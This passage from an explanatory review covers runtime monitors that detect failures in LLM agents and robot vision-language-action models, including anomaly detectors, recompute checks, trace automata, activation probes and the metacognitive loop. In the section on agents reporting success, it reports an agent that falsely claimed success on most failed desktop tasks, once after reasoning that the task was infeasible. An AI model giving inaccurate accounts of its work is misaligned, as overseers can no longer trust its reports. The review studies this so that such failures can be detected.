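3. When the next step arrives, the monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs and squares the result. The largest value is the surprise. If the monitor predicts 200 words of output, gets 500 and is usually wrong by 100, the surprise is (300/100)² = 9. Several networks with different random connections do this, and the monitor averages their results.
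4. CUSUM adds up the surprise over the run.

The alarm fires when the largest of the three sums exceeds the threshold. Keeping the sums separate matters because a change in the four token numbers would hardly affect an average over all 43. Separating the sums matters more than the choice of network. When Dubey gave the conventional network the same separate sums, it did better than the echo-state network. The echo-state network's main advantage is therefore that it is quick to retrain.

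The tests cover 2,823 runs, although the paper is inconsistent about how many came from live agents with real tools (all of them in one passage, 770 in another). The agents used two small Qwen 2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. To produce failures at known steps, Dubey introduced faults deliberately. Detection varied widely across nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every fault:

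| Fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% on four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor works best when a fault changes the agent's behavior. An agent that receives the wrong document may keep reading and summarizing as usual, so the monitor has no change to detect. Adding nine measurements, such as how closely a search result matches the query, raised detection of faulty content from 27% to 58%. A second language model acting as a judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. The monitor caught every run with corrupted context in the same set.

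The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler method with no memory. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was only 9 points. In example runs with four types of fault, the alarm fired one step after the fault began. The only average lead time reported, 4.6 steps, comes from a simulator in which Dubey generated the 43 numbers directly, so it is weak evidence about real agents.

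Natural failures were harder to detect than deliberate faults. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed without any deliberate fault. Seven stopped without an answer, three contained made-up counts, and one mixed in material that its sources did not support. The statistical monitors caught one of the three runs with made-up counts and tended to give failing runs lower anomaly scores than healthy ones (AUROC 0.31 to 0.42). Even with a baseline from healthy runs at the same temperature, 36% of healthy runs set off a false alarm. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests the figures for deliberate faults are optimistic.

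### Checks that recompute the answer

Some failures that the statistical monitor missed are easy to catch with ordinary code. A five-line program that tests whether a run ended with an empty message or an unfinished tool call caught all seven silent stops, with no false alarms. Dubey went on to write three more checks:

- The totals check adds up the figures that the agent's tools returned and compares the result with the total in the agent's answer.
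- The coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required.
- The contract check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce.

These checks need no threshold and no training on healthy runs. On one set of runs, the totals check caught 60% of failures, and adding the coverage check raised this to 96%. The checks raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The echo-state monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the correct runs.

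Dubey wrote the checks after looking at the failures in that set, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the totals check caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 correct runs. With a sample of 64, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The contract check raised no false alarms in a larger sample of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context and nearly always fired within one step of the fault.

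The tasks suited this approach because each answer contained a total that code could recompute, and Dubey knew which tool calls were necessary. A support desk could check whether an agent had read the log before closing a ticket, but not whether its advice was good. The checks also accept any wrong value that looks plausible. If a tool returns a price of $40 instead of $60, the agent's total will match the tool results but still be wrong.

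### Going back to an earlier step

Dubey also tested what to do when a check fails. The program returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with a hint. Because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, the comparison included a fresh attempt without a hint. These are the average results for 55 wrong runs, each repaired three times:

| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
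|---|---|
| No hint | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values it had found | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only hint that did significantly better than a fresh attempt after correction for testing several hints. It raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%, recovering 25 failed runs and spoiling none. Adding the values did not help, even though 26 of the 55 hints with values contained the correct total. The recovery rate was 45% without the values and 36% with them, a difference of only about five runs that may be due to chance. Still, agents could recover when told where to look again, without being given the answer.

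Trying again helps only if the result can be different. In a smaller test with the echo-state monitor, going back fixed four of five sudden changes of goal but did not fix loops or tool errors, because a broken tool returned the same broken result. The alarm still helped with loops by ending those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

### When an agent reports success and has failed

The agent's own report would be a simpler alarm than any of these. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Their agent, built on the model Qwen 3.7 Plus, completed 290 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it ended by reporting success. It ran out of steps in six others, and a content filter stopped it in the last. The agent could have declared a task failed at any point, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. Reports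 of success from a weaker agent were even less reliable, with only 44.9% correct.

The agent's reasoning text was more informative than its final report. Phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Part of the difference is due to length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible but then reported it as done. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agent monitored its progress but did not use the result for control.

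CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built, runs outside the agent and combines six signals:

- how often such phrases occurred in the last ten steps
- how unusual the step was in duration, length and effect on the screen, compared with successful steps of the same type
- how far the new screenshot differed from a prediction
- how many tokens the model produced
- how the run had divided its time among different screens
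- how new the current screen was

CURA puts the signals on a common scale, adds them together and feeds the result into CUSUM. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold from successful runs. The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms, one that accumulates token counts and one that fires after a fixed number of steps:

| Limit on false alarms | CURA's false-alarm rate | Failures CURA caught | Token alarm caught | Step alarm caught |
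|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA was tested on runs that were not used to set its threshold. The simpler alarms had no such separate test, so the comparison slightly favors them. At the strictest limit on false alarms, CURA was no better than counting tokens. It did better only when the designer could accept more false alarms.

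At the 10% limit, CURA fired a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it caught. That is a long lead time in runs of up to 100 steps, but it measures the time to the end of the run, not to the mistake. If an agent deleted the wrong file at step 10 and searched for it until step 60, an alarm at step 20 would have a lead time of 40 steps but would come too late to save the file.

CURA caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent usually finished quickly, repeated little and confidently reported success. In one document task, the agent followed its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required formatting, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 with the right content, and the difference was not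 visible in its behavior.

Kumar and colleagues also used the alarm to call in a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm called the stronger model on 38 and the agent recovered 23. Letting the stronger model plan all 70 tasks from the start also recovered 23. The alarm therefore matched this result with about half as many interventions, although 13 changed outcomes in each group are consistent with ordinary variation between runs. CURA also raised false alarms on 46 successful tasks, eight of which failed when repeated under supervision. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305.

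### Repetition as a warning sign

Counting how often an agent returns to the same kind of activity takes even less computation. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn recorded runs into an automaton, a set of states with links showing which state can follow which. Each state is the agent's latest type of activity. For example, the sequence search, edit, search, execute produces links from search to edit, edit to search, and search to execute. Two thousand runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, produced only 25 states.

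The obvious alarm would fire when an agent makes a transition that the automaton does not contain. This fails because unsuccessful runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones, and the share of a run that the automaton can reproduce predicts failure no better than chance. The alarm relies instead on the cycle rate, a measure of how repetitive a run is. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues report every column below except the fourth. The false-alarm rates in the fourth follow from their figures if the test runs failed as often as the whole set, 84.3% of the time:

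| Cycle rate at which the alarm fires | Failures caught | Alarms that are right | Sound runs that trigger it | Average firing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% | 59% of the run |
| Above 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% | 63% |
| Above 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% | 47% |
| Above 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 72% | 39% |

The last row can be worked out for 1,000 runs, of which 843 fail and 157 succeed. The alarm catches 718 of the failures. If 86.4% of its alarms are right, it must fire 831 times, so it also fires on 113 of the successful runs, or 72% of them. Cho and colleagues call this the balanced threshold and recommend it for alerting a human operator. The precision looks high only because most runs fail, and an alarm on every run would be right 84.3% of the time.

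They recommend the highest threshold for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent. This is more convincing, but the test set probably contained only about 60 successful runs, so the absence of false alarms is again compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 5%.

About 44% of the failing runs were long and stuck in editing loops, with an average cycle rate of 0.924. The other 56% were much shorter, had an average cycle rate of 0.755 and nearly always ended with the agent submitting a wrong solution. A high threshold catches the worst loops, but a threshold low enough to catch the short failures as well is one that most successful runs also exceed. Repetition is also not a sign of failure in every task. In WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, successful runs contained an average of 9.9 loops, compared with 6.4 in failing runs, so an alarm on repetition would go off more readily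 in successful runs.

### Robots that turn images into movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. It may begin a task well and then fail because the light changes or something blocks the camera. Its output usually includes no total to recompute and no written reasoning to search for signs of trouble, so many monitors for these models read their activations.

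SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) is a small network that reads the activations and produces a failure score throughout the run. It learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, and the alarm fires when the score crosses a conformal threshold. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues trained their own copy of SAFE and tested it on six sets of simulated tasks under changing conditions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, and its false alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%, against a target of 10%.

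A successful robot stops when it has finished, but a failing one in the simulator continues until time runs out, so tests like these can favor an alarm that only tracks elapsed time. On one set of tasks, such an alarm would have caught every failure with false alarms on 10.1% of successes, but only by waiting until most successful runs had ended. The SAFE paper and Jadhav and colleagues therefore compare scores only up to the length of the shortest successful run of the same task, which makes elapsed time no better than guessing.

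Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, report a much higher AUROC of 0.972, but it measures how well their probe detects that a failing run is about to fail, not how well it separates failing runs from successful ones. They fitted the probe to one layer of OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, while it carried out five simulated tasks. A black rectangle over part of the image reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. The probe had to distinguish the last 15 steps before each failure from other steps of the same failing runs.

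Even that result may partly reflect timing, because steps before a failure tend to come late in a run. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may respond to progress through the task or to poor image quality. They also fitted and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A change of color caused no failures, so it could not test the probe. A comparison score based on how much the robot's actions varied after small changes to the image was no better than chance, at 0.496.

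The probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered run, with the threshold set so that 95% of steps in those runs stayed below it. Each step is a chance for a false alarm, and a long run has many steps. Some of the warnings may have been correct, because "unaltered" means only that the image was not changed, and OpenVLA failed 43% of such runs in the main test. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs and describe the result as a calibration check, not an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

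### What changing conditions do to an alarm

A change in conditions can make an alarm less reliable in two ways. The scores may all rise or fall together, so that failing runs still score higher than sound ones but the old threshold is in the wrong place. Or the scores may stop separating failing runs from sound ones, in which case changing the threshold won't help.

Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after it was moved to another language model, because what counted as normal had changed with the model. The tasks and tools stayed the same, but the change from Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B left the monitor with an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The Llama runs were not unusually difficult to monitor, since a monitor fitted to healthy runs of the Llama agent reached 0.885.

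Other monitors lost less. Kumar and colleagues' monitor, CURA, still had an AUROC of 0.717 with the stronger planner that tripled its false-alarm rate, so a new threshold would restore some of its value. Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one language model's runs of customer-service tasks and tested them on another's, and the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786. Their automata may transfer better because the tools and the task determine much of the order of activities, whichever model is used.

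Retraining after every known change is the simplest remedy, but nobody announces that a camera has slipped. Jadhav and colleagues designed Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF) to keep learning during use. The only thing it needs to be told is whether each finished run succeeded. It keeps most of its network fixed and adjusts only the last layer, a list of weights *θ* that turns 130 numbers *z* into a failure score *θ*·*z*. After each run it chooses the weights that minimise

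Σ (*y* − *θ*·*z*)² + *a*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

Here *y* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and *θ*₀ holds the original weights. The first term fits the scores to the outcomes so far, with slightly less weight on old runs. The second keeps the weights close to the original ones until there is enough evidence to move them. (A further small term keeps the calculation stable.)

The threshold changes separately, and only after successful runs. It rises by 0.045 if the run set off the alarm and falls by 0.005 if it didn't. Nine successful runs without an alarm therefore offset one false alarm, which keeps the long-run false-alarm rate near the 10% target. Failed runs must be excluded because an alarm on a failed run is correct. When Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold change after every run, each correct alarm made the next one less likely. The false-alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%,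 but detection fell from 94.1% to 29.4%.

They tested SFF in simulation with dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera and worn parts. On four of five test sets, its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of a fixed version of the same monitor, which did not keep learning. On the fifth there was no clear difference. On the main test set, SFF caught 48% of failures in less time than the shortest successful run took, compared with 39% for the fixed monitor. It also raised fewer early false alarms.

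The false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% overall, but when light and objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%, depending on the test set. Up to 78% of runs failed under these conditions, which left few successful runs for correcting the threshold. The fixed monitor's false-alarm rate also rose, to between 14% and 28%.

The tests on real robots used 434 recorded runs by four VLAs. After a switch to another task or another version of the VLA, the fixed monitor had an average AUROC of 0.536 and SFF had 0.656. SFF was no better than the fixed monitor in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 it had reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the fixed monitor. Before the switch, SFF scored lower (0.56) than the fixed monitor (0.62) and SAFE (0.68). There is no false-alarm rate for the real robots, because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold.

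SFF depends on knowing how each run ended. When a fifth of the outcomes were reversed, its AUROC fell on every simulated test set, by up to 0.038. If an alarm stops the robot, how the run would have ended also remains unknown, but this had little effect in simulation when only half of the alarms stopped the run.

### What each monitor can detect

The monitors differ more in the kinds of failure they detect than their AUROCs suggest:

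| Monitor | Loops | Missing steps | Leaving the task | Bad input or perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo-state monitor | Often caught | Misses silent stops | Catches most sudden changes of goal, misses slow ones | Weak without the extra content measurements |
| Dubey's fixed checks | Some, when tool results have an impossible form | Catches missing required calls and empty endings | Contract check caught none | Catches impossible results, misses plausible ones |
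| CURA | Best on long, unproductive runs | Weak when a run ends quickly | No separate result | Missed a plan based on wrong assumptions |
| Trace automaton | Catches extreme loops without false alarms | Rejects most sequences with an artificial gap, but this does not predict real failures | No separate result | Cycle rate ignores content |
| Activation probe | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | Strong with part of the image covered, weaker with a shifted image |
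| SAFE and SFF | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | Moderate under changes of light, objects and camera |

Unlike most of the software tests, which vary the form of failure, the robot tests vary its cause. A monitor that scores well when a robot operates in dim light may be detecting the clumsy movements that follow from bad perception rather than the bad perception itself.

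No monitor covers every column, but several are fast enough to run together. The echo-state monitor and its measurements take less than a thousandth of a second per step, and the automaton takes less than that for a whole run. But false alarms add up, so two independent alarms that each interrupt 5% of sound runs will together interrupt almost 10%. The fixed checks are the easiest to add because they raised no false alarms in the tests.

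### Failed priorities and failed gates

These alarms mostly detect a failed priority or gating process by its later effects. None of them monitors the list of waiting goals or what a filter has rejected. For example, when Dubey changed an agent's goal partway through a run, the monitor responded to the unfamiliar text and actions that followed, without any information about how the agent had chosen the goal. If the wrong goal takes over gradually, each step is close to what the monitor predicts from the previous one, which is probably why it misses slow drift.

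Kumar and colleagues come closest to watching a gate directly. Before their agent starts work, a gate inspects the computer and refuses tasks that look impossible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The gate's own activity, such as how many tokens it used and how long it took, predicted run failure with an AUROC of 0.69. But a gate may work longer simply because a task is hard, so its activity does not show that it has made the wrong decision.

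Mahato and Ren recorded one type of event that could indicate a failure of selection: the robot's gripper closes near an object other than the one in the instruction. Their main results combine these events with drops, stalled progress and runs that exceed the time limit. A probe trained only on wrong-object events might detect the mistake before the robot reaches for the object, but it would need many more examples of this failure.

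A monitor that learned from healthy runs would not detect a faulty duplicate filter at the support desk, because it would have learned to treat the filter's usual omissions as normal. CURA and the automaton would also have little evidence of the fault, because the agent handles the tickets it receives without loops or errors.

The coverage check is the most promising of these methods for catching such omissions because it starts from what should have happened. It would fire if a priority rule had delayed a required call too long, a gate had blocked it, or the model had omitted it, but it would not show which of these had happened. At the support desk, the check could require a reply to every ticket, even one marked "duplicate". In Dubey's tests, the check ran when the agent gave its answer. If each required call had a latest sensible starting time, as the goals in Norman and Long's warehouse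 did, the check could fire while the agent still had time to act.

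## Diagnosis and repair after the alarm

When an alarm fires in time, the agent has a suspended task but very little information about the cause. If a ticket gets no reply, for example, the repair depends on whether the filter, a priority rule or the model is at fault.

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a design for this stage called the metacognitive loop. They wanted to cure brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail completely when conditions move slightly outside those it was built for. The loop has three steps:

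1. *Note.* The agent compares what it observes with what it expected. A mismatch is an anomaly.
2. *Assess.* It works out how serious the anomaly is and what probably caused it.
3. *Guide.* It chooses a response, such as trying again, relearning, changing strategy or asking for help, and puts it into effect. It then watches whether the response works.

One example is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency. The vehicle ran into a fence it could not detect and kept trying to drive forward. Another is a satellite that followed a command to turn away from Earth. Its antenna turned away too, so it could not receive the command to turn back. A vehicle that expected to move when its wheels turned, or a satellite that expected regular contact with Earth, could have detected the problem without any knowledge of fences or antennas.

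*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) gives a general argument for this kind of monitoring. The world is too large to model completely, and nobody can know in advance which changes in it will matter. An agent's own performance is much easier to model, and a change that matters should affect it. But an agent that monitors only its performance will miss an improvement in a place it has learned to avoid.

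A contradiction among an agent's own beliefs can also serve as a warning. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that believes a ticket is both open and not open could prove anything. Anderson and Perlis use *active logic*, in which reasoning proceeds in numbered time steps and a conclusion counts only once the program has drawn it. If the program believes both *P* and not-*P* at step *i*, a rule adds a statement at step *i* + 1 that records the conflict. The program can then stop using either belief until it knows which is wrong. It can't detect a contradiction that follows only from several beliefs together until it derives that contradiction. No general procedure can find all of these, so Anderson and Perlis handle only the ones the program derives.

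### The 2006 experiment

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that learns by trial and error. It moves around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners, and after reaching a reward it restarts on a random square. The program uses Q-learning, which stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every square *s* and move *a*, an estimate of the reward the move will lead to. After each move it updates that value:

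*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) is the value of the best move from the new square. The constant *α*, set to 0.5, determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and *γ*, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program usually takes the move with the highest value, but 5% of the time it moves at random to keep exploring.

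The program learned for 10,000 moves. Then the rewards changed without warning, and it continued for another 10,000. Anderson and colleagues measured its average reward per move as a fraction of the best possible average. They tried 22 changes and ran each 20 times. The mildest change swapped rewards of 19 and 21, and the most severe swapped a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10.

Q-learning can recover from such a swap without a monitor, but slowly. Suppose a move into the first corner has a stored value of 10, and the corner now gives a reward of −10. One visit lowers the value to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0. Squares further away keep their high values for much longer, so the program keeps heading for that corner. It also avoids the other corner, which now gives the positive reward. Even from a square next to the other corner, it has only a 1.25% chance per move of entering it (a 5% chance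 of a random move, times one direction in four).

Anderson and colleagues scored the severity of each change by dividing the number of squares where the best direction had changed by 16, then adding three points if a penalty had become a reward and one if a reward had become a penalty. Swapping 10 and −10 scores 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8, and swapping 19 and 21 scores 0. The plain learner did worse as severity rose, with a correlation of −0.85.

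They then added monitors. The simplest stored the reward expected in each corner and, after three unexpected rewards in a row, discarded everything the program had learned. A more sensitive monitor also counted a violation if the wait for a reward was three times as long as expected, or if the average reward per move fell to 85% of its expected value. Two further versions used this sensitive monitor but kept the learned values and raised the share of random moves to 80%, either for 2,000 moves or with a gradual return to 5%.

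The last version matched its response to the seriousness of the problem. Each violation scored points: two for slow or low rewards, and one to four for an unexpected reward. A drop in a reward from 25 to 5 scored three points, while a drop from 21 to 19 scored one. After three violations the monitor added up the points. If the total was above seven, it restarted the program, erasing what the program had learned. Otherwise, it temporarily raised the share of random moves by ten percentage points for each point scored. Three drops from 25 to 5 would therefore cause a restart, while three drops from 21 to 19 would only raise random moves from 5% to 35%. The monitor then waited 2,000 moves before responding again, to give the repair time to work.

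| Version | Performance over all moves after the change | Performance over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor, start again | 0.545 | No figure |
| Sensitive monitor, start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive monitor, 80% random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive monitor, random moves falling gradually from 80% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Graded response | 0.567 | No figure |

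The graded version did about 7% better than no monitor. Anderson and colleagues found that monitoring generally helped more when the change was more severe. The ranking also depends on when performance is measured. The version that explored most did worst overall but best at the end, so it might have ranked first overall in a longer test.

### When the repair does harm

A correct alarm can do damage, as the mildest change shows. When the rewards of 19 and 21 swap places, the best direction stays the same in every square. The simple monitor correctly detected the change, but it then discarded a good policy and performed much worse than the plain learner until it had relearned nearly the same one. The sensitive monitor also overreacted to minor problems, and it went through three or four policies in some runs.

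The graded monitor had the opposite weakness. The program sometimes mistook a severe change for a mild one and explored a little when it should have started again, because it needs to visit the places that changed to judge how much has changed, and its old policy kept it away from some of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest forcing the program to visit particular squares after an alarm, which would mean gathering evidence before choosing a repair.

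The 2006 article says the graded monitor did at least as well as the plain learner in all cases, but two later papers from the same group mention that it sometimes did worse after moderately severe changes.

According to Anderson and colleagues, monitoring improves performance if *DV* > *FI*, where *D* is the number of true detections, *V* is the average benefit of each, *F* is the number of false alarms, and *I* is the average harm of each. This leaves out the resources used to run the monitor. They measure both *V* and *I* as the area between the curves of performance over time with and without the intervention. Suppose a needless restart lowers performance by 0.3 for 2,000 moves, a loss of 600 units, and a useful restart raises it by 0.3 for 8,000 moves, a gain of 2,400. Monitoring then improves performance if there are fewer than four false alarms for every true detection. A single run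 produces only one of the two curves, so a designer needs repeated runs to estimate the other.

Changes were also easy to detect in the grid, because each reward was a fixed number and one unexpected reward proved that something had changed. Anderson and colleagues argue that the method should also work for rewards that vary by chance, if the program stores a range of expected values, but they did not test this. They expect the largest benefit in systems that do not learn continuously, since these will not recover from a change on their own.

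### From a warning to a cause

The graded monitor's scoring rules apply only to programs that collect rewards. To avoid writing new rules for every system, the group built a general module that a designer can attach to an existing program, the *host*. The designer tells the module what the host expects and which corrections it can make. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, justifies the general module by claiming that a few strategies are enough for almost any anomaly. Examples include trying again, ignoring the problem, checking the equipment, making small random changes, starting training, asking for help, giving up and shutting down.

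The module stores its general knowledge in three linked *ontologies*, or networks of concepts. Anderson, Schmill and colleagues use the grid program to explain them in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*. Suppose the program moves into a corner where it expects a reward and gets nothing.

1. The *indications* ontology describes what looks wrong. The program's position changed as expected, but the reward did not arrive. The module classifies this as a problem with a reward, and with the immediate effect of an action.
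2. The *failures* ontology lists possible causes. A missing reward may mean a sensor failure or a model error. Each has more specific forms: the sensor may report nothing or report wrongly, and the model error may be a bad prediction or a bad procedure.
3. The *responses* ontology lists repairs. A bad prediction leads to "modify predictive models", which for this host means either discarding the stored values or exploring more.

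An earlier version went directly from indications to responses. The group added the middle layer because one symptom can have several causes, each of which can also produce other symptoms. At the support desk, a sudden fall in held-back tickets could mean a broken filter or a quiet afternoon, and only the filter would need repair.

In a later version the ontologies form a Bayesian network, which assigns each possible cause a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, rank responses by expected cost, which is the cost of a response multiplied by the probability that it will fail. If exploring more costs 3 and has a 50% chance of failing, its expected cost is 1.5. Discarding the stored values might cost 10 and have a 20% chance of failing, which gives 2, so the module should explore first.

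This formula is flawed because it gives any response that is certain to work an expected cost of zero. A complete rebuild that costs 1,000 and works 99.9% of the time would get an expected cost of 1 and rank ahead of low-cost exploration. Dividing each response's cost by its chance of success would be safer when the module can try one repair after another. Exploration would then score 6 and the rebuild about 1,001.

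If a repair fails, the module lowers its belief in that response, adds any new evidence, recalculates and tries the next one. The hard part is knowing that a repair has failed, because some repairs take time, some need the host's cooperation and some work only by chance. Schmill and colleagues call the timing of this judgment an open research problem. They also concede that the grid program offers so few choices that a programmer could have coded all the responses directly. The ontologies should be more useful in a complicated host, where a symptom in one component may come from another.

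The module had more to work out with a tank in the computer game Bolo. The tank's plan was to drive to the nearest pillbox (a small fort), drive over it to capture it, and repeat. This worked until the tank met armored pillboxes, which it could not drive over and which could destroy it. Without the module, the program would have repeated the attack with every new tank. The module expected the tank to survive, so it treated the tank's destruction as an anomaly and followed the links to a possible cause, a faulty procedure. It compared successful and failed attacks and found that only the failed ones involved armor. It then tried actions with unknown effects on armor until it found that firing reduced the armor, and it added firing to the plan.

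The module did repair the plan, using a solution nobody had given it. But the game replaces a destroyed tank, so a failed experiment does little harm. The links between the ontologies were also still very sparse, and Anderson and colleagues had not worked out how to weight them or whether the same weights would suit different hosts.

### Noticing a change without a list of expectations

The module depends on expectations that someone must supply or the system must learn. A planning program's behavior may change gradually without violating any particular expectation. Paisner, Perlis and Cox address this problem in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, using a simulated delivery company where a planner moves packages by truck and airplane between two cities.

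The planner describes each situation with symbolic statements such as "package A is inside truck B". Statements have no natural average, so the monitor counts how many of each type are true at each step. It then applies the *A-distance*, which measures how much the recent counts differ from an early sample of normal ones. Under the standard definition, one chooses a set of ranges, compares the share of each sample that falls within each range, and doubles the largest difference. For example, if three or more packages were inside trucks in 10% of the normal steps and 25% of the recent ones, and no other range shows a larger difference, the A-distance is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30.

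Paisner and colleagues use a *growing neural gas*, which summarises data as a changing set of points called nodes. It replaces a simple alarm that would fire when any A-distance exceeds a threshold, because the best threshold depends on which anomalies will occur. At each step, the A-distances for all types of statement form the coordinates of a new point. If that point is far from every node, the method creates a new node there. Otherwise, it moves the nearest node slightly towards the point. The method removes nodes that match nothing for a long time.

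The monitor first runs on normal data and records how far the most distant regularly used node lies from the origin, where all A-distances are zero. It then treats any later step that matches a node beyond this distance as an anomaly. In one of their examples, the A-distances are 0.13, 0.16 and 0.13 at the first step and 0.36, 0.20 and 0.32 at the fourth, so the distance from the origin (the square root of the sum of squares) rises from 0.24 to 0.52. The smallest of the later numbers, 0.20, concerns airplanes, so the fault probably involves trucks.

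To test the monitor, Paisner and colleagues removed the planner's ability to unload either trucks or airplanes. Each test set contained 500 normal plans and one or two stretches of 100 plans, some or all of which came from the impaired planner. The new method scored slightly below the best fixed threshold on every set. But finding that threshold required knowing which plans were anomalous, while the new method needed only normal data.

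The monitor also helped with diagnosis. Except at the edges of each anomalous stretch, truck faults matched one group of nodes and airplane faults matched another. Within each group, the matching nodes lay further from the origin as impaired plans filled the recent sample. Paisner and colleagues call this distance the severity of the anomaly, but it measures how unusual the behavior is, not how much harm it does, so an unusually efficient set of plans could score as severe. The monitor also has to wait for unusual steps to accumulate in its sample, so it suits lasting faults better than sudden ones.

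### Outside the small test worlds

The group attached the loop to more realistic systems, including a program that controls simulated trains from typed English commands. If there were several trains in Boston, a user might type "Send the Boston train to New York", see the wrong one leave, and type "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program would have sent the same train again. The version with the loop treated the repeated command as a contradiction, inferred that it might have picked the wrong train, and chose another. A later version asked the user what "Metro" meant when it didn't recognize the word.

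*Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012), the final report on one of the group's projects, also lists physical robots, Mars-style rovers and a simulated air traffic control system as hosts. When simulated search-and-rescue robots collided more often, the monitor adjusted their speed, safe distance from obstacles and planning time. Perlis and Cox write that the loop improved performance in every type of system they tried, but their account of this work contains no success rates or false-alarm rates. The work shows that engineers could connect the loop to many kinds of host. Haidarian and colleagues describe the evidence for the loop's generality as preliminary results from pilot studies.

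### Responses that need no diagnosis

An agent can also respond to an alarm without finding the cause. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a decision module switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

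Suppose a warehouse cart travels at up to 2 meters per second, and its simple controller brakes at 1 meter per second squared. The cart needs *v*²/2*a* = 2 meters to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 meters between checks, so the module must take over once an obstacle is 2.2 meters away. The cart will then stop in time however badly the complex controller has failed, provided that the brakes, the sensors and the decision module still work.

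The guarantee requires an exact definition of safety and a simple controller that can maintain it. Neither exists for most of what a support desk does. The closest equivalent would be to send tickets to engineers in order of arrival, which is slow but doesn't depend on the filter. Simplex also leaves many failures of competence uncorrected. A cart that circles an empty aisle all day never comes near an obstacle, so the module never takes over.

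Restarting from a saved state needs even less preparation, but whether it helps depends on the cause of the failure. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only 12.5% of the time. If a broken tool causes the failure, the third attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, as Apollo's recurring overload and Dubey's agents with tool errors showed. A restart also cannot undo what the agent has done outside its own memory, such as sending an e-mail.

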